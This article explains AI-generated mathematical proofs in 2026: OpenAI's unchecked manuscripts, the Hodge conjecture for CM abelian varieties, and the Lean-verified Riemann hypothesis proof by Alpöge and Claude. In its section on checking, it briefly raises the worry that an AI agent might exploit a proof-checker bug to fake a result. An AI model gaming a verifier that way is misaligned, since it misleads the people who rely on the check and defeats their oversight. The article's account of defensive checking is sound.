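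In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the papers, "if and when" they understood them. Xie already has a small example. One OpenAI manuscript gives a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer logical circuits, and Xie used a single lemma from it to derive a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. The proof is to follow in a separate paper. So at least one useful piece of the release was readable enough to reuse, though Xie had AI help in finding it.

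The Lean code is no easier to read. The code for one important result in computer science, that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, uses obfuscated names for its definitions. Mathematicians normally choose descriptive names, but a reader of this code would have to work out what each name means.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared the structure of their formal proofs with that of proofs in Mathlib. A good intermediate claim, or lemma, shortens a proof because a mathematician can prove it once and use it repeatedly. It also gives a human reader a place to pause and review the argument so far. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their lemmas than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

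Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof would be if its author proved every repeated piece only once, and how much of that reduction the author had already achieved. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI's model makes heavier use of automated commands, which generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs without such commands, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib is a demanding standard because volunteers edit it for reuse. Aryal measured only the Lean code, so his figures do not explain why Lee's colleague found a manuscript unintelligible.

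### The checking still to do

The release includes 419 manuscripts without Lean proofs, which need a full reading. Some of the 300 with Lean proofs need one too, because Buzzard found mismatches between code and paper. At the rate he found, about 13%, that adds about 39 manuscripts, for a total of about 458, or nearly two-thirds of the release.

If a specialist could check each of these in two working weeks, which is optimistic for a 200-page paper, the whole job would take one person about twenty years. Several hundred people could finish it in about a month if any of them could check any paper, but only a few may be qualified to check a given one, and they have other work. Two weeks of a specialist's time also costs more than the $100 to $1,000 of computing that went into an average result, so OpenAI can produce these papers faster and more cheaply than anyone can check them by hand.

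The estimate of 458 is too high in one respect, because manuscripts in the same family often share an argument, and a reader who has checked one will check the next more quickly. But it leaves out the 260 or so manuscripts whose Lean code appears to state the main theorem, and somebody still has to compare those statements with the papers. If they contained mistakes as often as the 50 translations from the *Annals*, more than 50 of them would need correcting.

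More Lean proofs would leave less for people to read. Xie later checked a newer snapshot of the repository and found a link to a Lean proof of a famous Paul Erdős conjecture, which the first survey had listed as lacking one. But some of the other proofs that Xie most wanted people to check still had no Lean version, including the one on Hilbert's tenth problem and the Hodge proof that Kim was using.

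## The Hodge conjecture case that Kim was describing

The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathematicians can detect certain features of such a shape by studying its holes, and according to the conjecture, these features always come from smaller pieces also defined by polynomial equations. The Scottish mathematician William Hodge presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950, and it is now one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. OpenAI's manuscript covers only one family of shapes, the CM abelian varieties.

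### Holes, cycles and Hodge classes

The shapes in the conjecture are smooth projective varieties. Each consists of all the complex solutions to some polynomial equations, together with points at infinity, and has no corners or self-crossings. One example is the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x. Mathematicians call it a curve because a single complex number is enough to fix a position near any point on it. But a complex number has two real coordinates, so the curve is shaped like the surface of a doughnut.

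Cohomology records a shape's holes, sorted by dimension. For each whole number k, a variety X has a space of classes H^k(X, ℚ), where ℚ means that one can add the classes and multiply them by fractions. The doughnut surface has two independent classes for k = 1, because one can loop around it in two different ways, along the ring and through the hole. It has one class for k = 2, for the closed surface as a whole.

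An algebraic cycle is a sum of pieces of X, each defined by further polynomial equations and multiplied by a rational number. If X is a surface, the pieces might be curves. Each piece determines a cohomology class. A piece with p fewer complex dimensions than X has 2p fewer real dimensions, so its class lies in H^{2p}(X, ℚ).

Many classes cannot come from cycles because they fail a condition from calculus. Each complex coordinate z on X has a mirror image z̄, its complex conjugate, and every class splits into parts of type (a, b), built from a differentials dz and b differentials dz̄. A class that comes from a cycle always has type (p, p), with equal numbers of dz and dz̄. Mathematicians call a class a Hodge class if it has type (p, p) and rational coefficients, or in symbols, if it lies in H^{2p}(X, ℚ) ∩ H^{p,p}(X).

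The rational Hodge conjecture is the statement that every Hodge class comes from an algebraic cycle. It is hard to prove because the definition of a Hodge class involves no polynomials, so a mathematician has to find the equations that define the cycle without any hint of what they are.

The word "rational" matters because the corresponding statement with whole-number coefficients fails, even for abelian varieties, according to a recent proof cited in *On the integral Tate conjecture for abelian varieties* (Milne, 2025).

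Solomon Lefschetz proved the case p = 1 in 1924, as Brantner (2026) recalls in *The Tate Conjecture for Ordinary Calabi-Yau Threefolds*. The pieces here are divisors, which have one dimension fewer than X. Intersecting divisors gives pieces of lower dimension, so the conjecture also holds for any Hodge class that is a combination of products of divisor classes.

### Abelian varieties and complex multiplication

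There is a rule for adding two points on an elliptic curve to get a third. One can picture the curve as the plane of complex numbers divided by a grid, where points in the same position in different cells count as the same point. Adding points on the curve then means adding complex numbers.

For y² = x³ − x the grid is square. A quarter-turn of the plane, which is multiplication by i, takes a square grid to itself, so it also gives a symmetry of the curve. In coordinates it sends (x, y) to (−x, iy). The new point is still on the curve because both sides of the equation change sign. Applying the symmetry twice gives (x, −y), the negative of the original point, as expected from i² = −1. On most elliptic curves, points can be multiplied only by whole numbers. A curve with extra multiplications, like this one, has complex multiplication, or CM.

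These extra symmetries produce extra Hodge classes. Pairs of points (P, Q) on an elliptic curve form a surface, and the part of its second cohomology of type (1, 1) has dimension four. For a typical elliptic curve, the space of Hodge classes has only dimension three, and three obvious curves account for it: the pairs with P fixed, the pairs with Q fixed, and the pairs with P = Q. For y² = x³ − x, the dimension rises to four. By Lefschetz's theorem, another curve must account for the extra dimension. It consists of the pairs (P, iP), where iP is P rotated by a quarter-turn.

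An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional version of an elliptic curve, again with a rule for adding points. It has complex multiplication if it has as many symmetries of this kind as its dimension allows. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (2026) describes two pieces of data that determine such a variety up to isogeny, a standard equivalence. The first is a CM field, a number system that plays the role of the fractions together with i. The second is a choice among the ways to place that field inside the complex numbers. These placements come in conjugate pairs, just as one can send i to i or to −i, and the choice takes one from each pair. A building block of dimension three has three pairs, so a row of three plus or minus signs records the choice.

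### What mathematicians knew before October

Lefschetz's theorem and its consequences settle the conjecture in dimensions up to three, so the first difficult case is dimension four. In the 1960s David Mumford found a four-dimensional CM abelian variety with Hodge classes of type (2, 2) that are not combinations of products of divisors. Mathematicians call such classes exceptional.

According to Cao, in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture*, John Tate told André Weil about the example in 1965, and Weil soon realised that it belonged to a whole family. An abelian variety with a symmetry that divides its complex directions into two equal groups automatically has exceptional classes, now called Weil classes. This made Weil doubt the conjecture, because he saw no reason why equations should exist to match classes that came from symmetry alone. He told Tate that he would "attempt to show that there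 is no such cycle", but he never succeeded.

Pierre Deligne later proved a theorem that number theorists could often use instead of the conjecture. If we apply a symmetry of the complex numbers that respects addition and multiplication to the coefficients of the equations defining a variety, we get another variety, and any cycle on the first becomes a cycle on the second. So the class of a cycle remains a Hodge class under every such change of coefficients. Deligne proved that every Hodge class on an abelian variety has this property, which is called being absolutely Hodge. His theorem shows that these classes behave in this respect like the classes of cycles, but it doesn't produce any cycles. Milne (2007) begins *Rational Tate classes* with Deligne's remark about seeking substitutes "in despair" of proving the conjectures themselves.

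In 2025 Eyal Markman proved that Weil's classes on four-dimensional abelian varieties come from cycles. Other mathematicians had already reduced every case up to dimension five to this one. *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (Broe and Jiang, 2026) gives this history. The Hodge conjecture was therefore known for all abelian varieties of dimension at most five before OpenAI's release.

The conjecture was still open in general for CM abelian varieties of higher dimension. Yves André had shown in 1992 that all their Hodge classes arise from Weil classes on other abelian varieties, and Fumio Hazama had shown that it was enough to deal with classes of type (2, 2). Two preprints from September 2026 made further progress. *A holomorphic (2,2)-Theorem for Abelian varieties of CM-type* (2026) gives an analytic version of the missing (2, 2) statement, with more flexible functions replacing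 polynomials. It also identifies the step needed to get from that version to cycles. *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* (2026) covers products of any number of copies of a single four-dimensional CM abelian variety.

### Why number theorists wanted the CM case

Number theorists often study equations modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainders. Modulo 5, the curve y² = x³ − x has eight points, including the one at infinity. Complex multiplication explains this number. The Frobenius map, which raises each coordinate to the fifth power, acts on the curve as multiplication by −1 + 2i. (With the opposite choice of i, it would be −1 − 2i.) The map fixes exactly these points, and their number is the squared length of 1 − (−1 + 2i) = 2 − 2i, which is 4 + 4 = 8.

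As in this example, every abelian variety over a finite field (such as the remainders modulo 5) is the reduction of a CM abelian variety over the complex numbers, up to isogeny and possibly after enlarging the field. This makes CM abelian varieties important in number theory even though they are rare.

The Tate conjecture is the counterpart of the Hodge conjecture over a finite field. It uses a form of cohomology on which the Frobenius map acts, and says that the classes this map leaves fixed, after a suitable rescaling, come from algebraic cycles. This condition replaces the Hodge conjecture's requirement that classes be of type (p, p), which can't be defined over a finite field because there are no complex coordinates.

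In the 1990s James Milne proved that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties over the complex numbers implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields, a result summarised in *The Tate Conjecture for Certain Abelian Varieties over Finite Fields* (Milne 1999). Part of the argument is simple, because if a cycle on a CM abelian variety represents a class, reducing the cycle's equations modulo a prime gives a cycle on the reduction. But abelian varieties can gain cycles when they are reduced, and Milne handled the additional classes using divisors, for which Tate had already proved the conjecture. *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (Milne 2022) states that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties also implies Grothendieck's standard conjectures for abelian varieties over finite fields.

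Peel did not report which technical details the Hodge result had removed from Kim's work. They may have concerned Shimura varieties, which are central to the Langlands programme. Pol van Hoften, one of Kim's doctoral advisers, has worked on Shimura varieties "of Hodge type", whose points represent abelian varieties with certain Hodge classes marked on them. To study such a space modulo a prime, one has to know what happens to the marked classes. This is easy if the classes come from cycles, because one can reduce the cycles' equations modulo the prime. Otherwise it may take a separate theorem. In 1994, for example, Don Blasius published a proof that Hodge classes on abelian varieties have a certain p-adic property, which classes of cycles have automatically.

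If Kim's work involved obstacles of this kind, he could remove some but not all of them by passing to a CM abelian variety and using a cycle there. *On the work of Jacob Tsimerman* (2026) notes that, without the Hodge conjecture, mathematicians do not know whether every Shimura variety describes a family of algebraic varieties, and a theorem about CM abelian varieties alone would not settle that.

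### OpenAI's manuscript

OpenAI's manuscript, *The rational Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties*, is dated 6 October 2026. It is number 664 in the list in *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a study that pairs OpenAI's manuscripts with papers by people. The manuscript's main theorem is that every rational Hodge class on every complex CM abelian variety comes from an algebraic cycle, with no restriction on the dimension or on p. Using Milne's work, the manuscript also derives the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields and one of the standard conjectures for abelian varieties in every characteristic.

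Xie puts the proof's length at about 3,900 lines of TeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. None of it has a Lean proof. According to the repository, OpenAI produced this result and one other outside its fixed computation procedure, so the average computing cost for the release may be a poor guide to the cost of this proof.

Xie also outlines the strategy. The first part reduces every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety to a single kind of problem, and a small example with plus and minus signs shows the idea. Take four three-dimensional abelian varieties with complex multiplication by the same field, and write the row of signs for each:

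| Variety | First sign | Second sign | Third sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | − | + |
| B | − | + | + |
| C | − | − | − |
| D | + | + | − |

Each column has two pluses and two minuses, so the product of the four varieties has Hodge classes of type (2, 2). Divisors would account for these classes if the rows formed two pairs of exact opposites, but no two rows are opposites.

Exchanging the second signs of A and B turns their rows into + + + and − − +. These are the opposites of C and D, so divisors account for the new classes. The remaining step is to find a cycle that links the old pair of varieties to the new one. Enough of these exchanges will turn any balanced list of rows, however long, into pairs of opposites. If such a cycle always exists for a single exchange, the argument therefore covers every Hodge class. Xie reports that the manuscript presents this part as a modest advance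 on earlier work by Hazama, André, Milne and others.

The second part constructs the cycle for an exchange. It uses ball quotients, which are highly symmetric surfaces, and theta series, which are infinite sums used to build differential forms on these surfaces. The construction works if a certain integral over the surface is not zero. When one ingredient is moved and most of the data stay fixed, the integral changes continuously, so a small enough move cannot make it zero. Rational positions lie close to every real one, so the ingredient can be moved to a rational position that has the other pattern of signs. A literature search for Xie's survey found no precedent for this step.

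A further argument provides maps to the required CM abelian varieties. It uses Hecke operators, which are symmetries associated with prime numbers, and determines the signs from how many times a prime divides certain numbers. This avoids a long classification theorem by Jonathan Rogawski that the proof might otherwise have relied on.

Xie identifies two places that need careful checking: the claim that the integral varies continuously, and a set of formulas that work together only if they use the same sign conventions. The second warning deserves attention because of the sign error in three other manuscripts from the release.

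One of those three was probably a manuscript from the same family, on eightfolds, that OpenAI has withdrawn. The CM manuscript does not cite it, and no step in the CM proof comes from any other paper in the family, although several of them use the CM result. A specialist could therefore judge this proof on its own, unlike OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem.

### Who has read it

An AI model did the initial reading for Xie's survey. A later review compared the theorems and some supporting arguments with OpenAI's files, but did not verify the proof. The survey is a useful starting point for specialists, and its outline is probably the most detailed public description of the argument.

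At least two papers by specialists cite the manuscript. Brantner mentions it in a note at the end of an October paper on a different case of the Tate conjecture, explaining that the two sets of results do not appear to overlap. Brantner takes no position there on whether OpenAI's proof is correct.

In November, Broe and Jiang went further, writing in their history of the subject that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties "was proved" in OpenAI's manuscript, which their bibliography lists without an author. They also deduce the consequence for the Tate conjecture over finite fields. This suggests that some specialists have begun to treat the result as established.

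However, Broe and Jiang's own theorem does not appear to need OpenAI's proof. They prove the Tate conjecture for four-dimensional abelian varieties over a much wider range of fields by combining new arguments with Markman's theorem and their own earlier papers. If OpenAI's proof were wrong, they would have to correct a sentence of historical background, whereas Kim might have to put the technical details back into his work. That may be one reason he was more cautious than they were.

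No specialist is known to have published a full check of the proof, and no Lean version, correction or withdrawal is known to have appeared since Peel's report. Specialists may have checked parts of the argument privately. Broe and Jiang may have had good reasons for accepting it, but a reader cannot tell from their citation how much of the proof they read.

### The September rumours about the full conjecture

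Some readers may have confused the CM case with the full Hodge conjecture, because the press had reported rumours about the full conjecture for weeks before the release. On 11 September, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* reported that OpenAI had told the *New York Times* of substantial progress on a second Millennium Prize problem after Navier–Stokes. The second problem was supposedly the Hodge conjecture.

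The American technology publication The Information then published Palazzolo's newsletter *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*. By 17 September, Sina's *OpenAI据报接近解决又一“千禧年大奖难题”，或将攻克霍奇猜想* (2026) had reported that OpenAI employees expected a solution soon. Cao had heard a different rumour, that OpenAI might have found a counterexample.

The October manuscript matches neither version. OpenAI's theorem confirms the conjecture in a special case, so it is not a counterexample. It is also far from a full proof, because it covers only CM abelian varieties. These are isolated examples even among abelian varieties, most of which belong to continuous families, and most smooth projective varieties are not abelian.

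The rumours may have begun with OpenAI's work on the CM case and become exaggerated as they spread. OpenAI may also have had a separate project on the full conjecture that it did not publish in October. Brantner's paper, which takes account of OpenAI's manuscript, still describes the Hodge conjecture as open in general.

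## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by computer and read by nobody

Computers had checked the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain it. No computer has checked OpenAI's Hodge proof, but specialists can study an outline of it.

### The hypothesis and the primes

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = Σ n^(−s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for instance, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p^(−s)), one for each prime p, gives the same function, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians can therefore learn about the primes by studying zeta.

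The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1. The function has just one smooth extension to the other complex numbers, except at s = 1, where it becomes infinite. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann proposed that the real part is always 1/2.

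The zeros affect how accurately we can estimate π(x), the number of primes up to x. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances from 2 to x gives the estimate Li(x), the integral of 1/ln t. Each nontrivial zero contributes a wave to the error in this estimate, and the wave grows roughly like x to the power of the zero's real part. The zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, whose wave would eventually outgrow those from zeros with real part 1/2, so the errors are smallest if every real part is 1/2.

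In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld turned this into an explicit limit. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in Li(x) is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is 10^12, a trillion, √x is a million and ln x is about 27.6, so the limit is about 1.1 million. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and Li(x) overshoots that count by 38,263, or about one part in a million. This error is well within the limit, but counting primes cannot prove that the limit holds for every x.

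Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like zeta with a repeating pattern of weights, such as

1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …

This function has a plus sign for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and a minus sign for those that leave remainder 3. Its zeros control how evenly the primes split between the two remainders. According to the generalized hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of all these functions also have real part 1/2.

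Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". One of them concerns a standard test of whether a number n is prime. A computer tries a series of numbers called bases, any of which may show that n is composite. In 1990 Eric Bach proved, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that if n is composite, some base up to 2(ln n)² will show it. A hundred-digit number therefore requires at most about 106,000 bases. Bach's theorem no longer needs its assumption, and nobody has to read Alpöge's proof to use the theorem.

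### Alpöge's announcement

An earlier attempt by Claude, in August, failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a lesser result. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both mathematicians at Anthropic, went through that work to see what was new, according to the company. Few people expected the full proof so soon. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus were still predicting a solution around 2035, as Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

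Mowshowitz quotes from the four-page note that Alpöge posted on 20 November as a file called "remark". In the note, Alpöge writes that he believes he has, "working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis". He says the method extends easily to the generalized hypothesis, and he expects that with more time it will also reach the extended hypothesis, which covers larger number systems. He had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a toy setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem, after which Claude got ahead of him.

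The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It starts with an OpenAI announcement about "Stepanov determinants", presumably the theorem that zeta has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That theorem is a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine reported on 19 October that human experts had come to understand an AI proof of it. Alpöge and Claude may therefore have started from something people already understood.

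In the note, Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". The press soon repeated the figure in several languages, and Yu Deng had it in mind when he said the proof could not possibly be readable. But on 23 November Alpöge admitted on X that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had worked from the Lean code to make the text as long as he could. Landymore gives the true length as about 60,000 pages.

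Alpöge had expected mathematicians to see the humour, according to *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a report in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報). He apologised and stood by the result. *The Week* was still printing the larger figure on 4 December, and wrongly suggested that the pages were another measure of the code. The joke did not affect the proof's standing, because nobody's confidence in it depended on the unpublished text.

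### Checking the proof

A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to get through the proof's 17 million lines. The people who vouch for the proof rely instead on a series of checks, each of which guards against a different kind of failure. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks on the day of the announcement and posted the results as they came in, under the title *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

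**The statement.** In his post on Xena, Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove, as in the example about even numbers, would be more dangerous.

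The formal Riemann hypothesis assumes that s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, that s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and that s is not 1. The conclusion is that the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the trivial zeros, which start at −2, and it uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The third is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta a placeholder value at 1.

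The last thing to check is the definition of zeta. Mathlib uses the properly extended function, not the infinite sum for every s. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so if the sum were the definition, every point to the left of the line where the real part is 1 would count as a zero, and the hypothesis would be false. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced the formal statement. In the same project they proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which they probably could not have done with faulty definitions. They posted their paper in March 2025, twenty months before the announcement, so nobody could have shaped the statement to fit Alpöge's proof.

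Not every theorem is this simple to state in Lean. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and as of November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Anyone who formalizes the proof that Kim is using will face a similar problem before reaching its first step.

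Alpöge's files could contain the right words and still prove a different theorem, for example if somebody had altered the copy of Mathlib that came with them. Sutherland compared all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical. The Lean and Mathlib communities also wrote a separate file that contains the statement and loads only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file.

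**Hidden assumptions.** Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. For this proof it lists three, all of them standard:

- Two statements that imply each other are interchangeable.
- If a collection is not empty, one can choose something from it.
- If a relation links two objects, they become equal when one groups objects by that relation. For example, 1 and 6 become the same number modulo 5.

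Mathematicians use all three axioms constantly. Lean records the "sorry" command, which marks an unfinished step, as an axiom, so any such step would have appeared in the list as a fourth. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and also had software scan the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. He describes this in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

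The kernel checks the proof of every theorem in the code, including minor lemmas. It works out what each proof establishes by fixed rules, using only definitions and theorems it has already accepted, and rejects the proof if the result doesn't match the theorem's statement. A human referee may tire by page 200, but the kernel applies the same rules throughout, however long the proof is.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that discoveries of kernel bugs spiked in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. But an exploit would be easy to hide in 17 million lines, so it was important to rule this out.

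By late evening on 20 November Sutherland had results from four checkers written by different people.

| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | An independent checker in the language Rust | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | A checker by Mario Carneiro | Accepted all the files, five of them only with a higher limit on the number of steps |
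| con-leche | A new checker by Joachim Breitner | Accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes |

An older version of con-leche had been unable to check the proof because it could not handle one unusual kind of definition. It had not found a mistake, and the newer version could handle the definition.

Agreement between checkers would still mean little if Lean's logic had a flaw, since they all follow that logic. Breitner wrote con-leche partly for this reason. He first tried, with Claude's help, to make a checker that would justify its every step in ordinary set theory, but it was too slow. Con-leche instead has a single proof, made in advance, that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This guarantee assumes that set theory is sound, as does nearly all of mathematics.

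Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and a hostile author could use this to fake a result or damage the reader's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated part of his machine, which ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

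For the Riemann proof, most of the checkers worked on an export, a plain list of definitions, statements and proofs with no executable code. It is about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland posted it with a digital fingerprint so people can check whether they have the same file. Anyone with a large enough computer can run con-leche on it in under four minutes.

**The people running the checks.** Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the company's AI helped to check its own proof. The verdicts came from the checkers, the logs are public, and the dozens of volunteers who compiled the code produced the same export, so people don't have to take Claude's word for the outcome. If they did, its involvement would be a serious weakness. To go undetected, an error would have to occur on many computers and get past several unrelated programs, at least one of which comes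 with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs.

### What people understand of the argument

Number theorists know a fair amount about the proof, starting with what Alpöge wrote in his note. Sutherland's checks would have come out the same if nobody had known any of the proof's ideas.

He describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a related problem. Mathematicians had long known a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves modulo a prime p. For an elliptic curve, it limits the difference between the number of points and p + 1 to at most 2√p. The curve y² = x³ − x modulo 5 has eight points, two more than the expected six, and the limit is about 4.5. The square root plays the same role here as in the error for Li(x).

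Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such limits. He constructed a function with a zero repeated many times at each point he wanted to count, just as (x − 1)³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 1. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if the zero at each point is repeated at least m times, there are at most d/m points. The difficulty is making m large while keeping d small.

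Mathematicians can test whether a zero is repeated by differentiating the function. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Stepanov's argument does not carry over directly to the ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with theta lifts. A theta lift uses a theta series to turn an automorphic form, a function with many symmetries, into an automorphic form of another kind. Applying one lift after another makes a chain. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, which means about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge, who singles out this suggestion in the note, expected it to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

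Bartosz Naskręcki's interactive guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), shows how the rest fits together and divides the argument into three parts.

The first and hardest part sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Each sum adds up primes and their powers with suitable weights and subtracts the expected total. The proof shows that particular combinations of these sums never exceed x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. The limit is proved only for x in certain ranges, from some number Y to Y^(3/2) (for example, from ten thousand to a million), but there are such ranges with Y as large as one likes.

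The second part deduces that no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would cause swings in the sums that grew like x^0.6. Taking ε = 0.005 gives an upper bound of x^0.545, which the swings would eventually exceed. The proof doesn't need a matching lower bound, because swings that go down must also go up. The combinations use only positive weights, so that the effects of different zeros cannot cancel out.

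The last part is short. If there were a zero with real part 0.4, its partner would have real part 0.6, which the second part rules out. Every nontrivial zero therefore has real part exactly 1/2.

Specialists can follow the second and third parts by familiar methods, and computers have also checked them separately, taking the ceiling as an assumption. The first part draws on a great deal of existing number theory. As well as theta lifts, it uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of number systems with matrices, and techniques from a theory that Kenkichi Iwasawa began developing in the 1950s. Caraiani had structures of this kind in mind when she called the proof a victory for human mathematics.

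Buzzard nevertheless said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to a news report of 24 November quoted by McBurnett. Judging by Naskręcki's map, mathematicians could see why a ceiling on the sums would imply the hypothesis, but could not yet explain why there should be such a ceiling, or why a chain of √X theta lifts should serve the same purpose as Stepanov's repeated zeros.

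Several people have since tried to fill the gap with written accounts, most with a good deal of help from AI. Rubinstein had a 164-page draft by 21 November, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a 265-page version the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and an inequality about prime powers, which serves as the ceiling. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. It also takes some inputs from the Lean code. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account that states exactly which steps it takes on trust. A reader can learn the outline of the argument from either document but would still have to rely on Lean for the hardest part.

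On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original, which confirms Alpöge's guess that most of his code was unnecessary. Rubinstein's group checked the compact edition with six kernels, and all of them accepted it. A person could conceivably read through the longer edition in about three and a half days at one line a second, though nobody follows a proof at that speed. Rubinstein has also written a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.

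On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians eager to hear the proof explained crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department for a talk by Jack Thorne, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recounts. Thorne is well placed to explain it because he researches automorphic forms and Galois representations, the main ingredients of the proof's hardest part.

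Axiom Math had by then applied the method to the extended Riemann hypothesis for families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that it has not formalized. Somebody, or some AI system, had evidently understood the method well enough to adapt it within ten days. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede doubt that anything so opaque should be called a proof. A number theorist who blogs under the pen name Persiflage (2026) is more hopeful. *Initial Thoughts on RH* compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book and taken it off the shelf, and Persiflage concludes there that "Now the work on RH can begin".

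### The 940-page manuscript

Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page document about the generalized Riemann hypothesis on the afternoon of 20 November, a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. It had nothing to do with Alpöge or Claude, but readers who came across it later could easily have mistaken it for the missing written version of the AI proof.

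The document was a draft called *The Music of the Primes* by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on his own proof without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had spent months reading the draft and suggesting changes. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) explained that the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, but it now seemed best to release the draft as it was. He called it a proposed proof that was "so far looking good" and asked people to check it quickly.

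Vakil wrote this on his blog for a geometry course, just before chairing a meeting at the society, and did not present it as the society's view. Persiflage still thought the post was a bad idea, because it implied the president's endorsement and gave the press a story about a battle between humans and machines. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, did announce that day that a human proof was emerging while mathematicians raced to verify the AI one. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself was saying within five days that the manuscript was far from ready.

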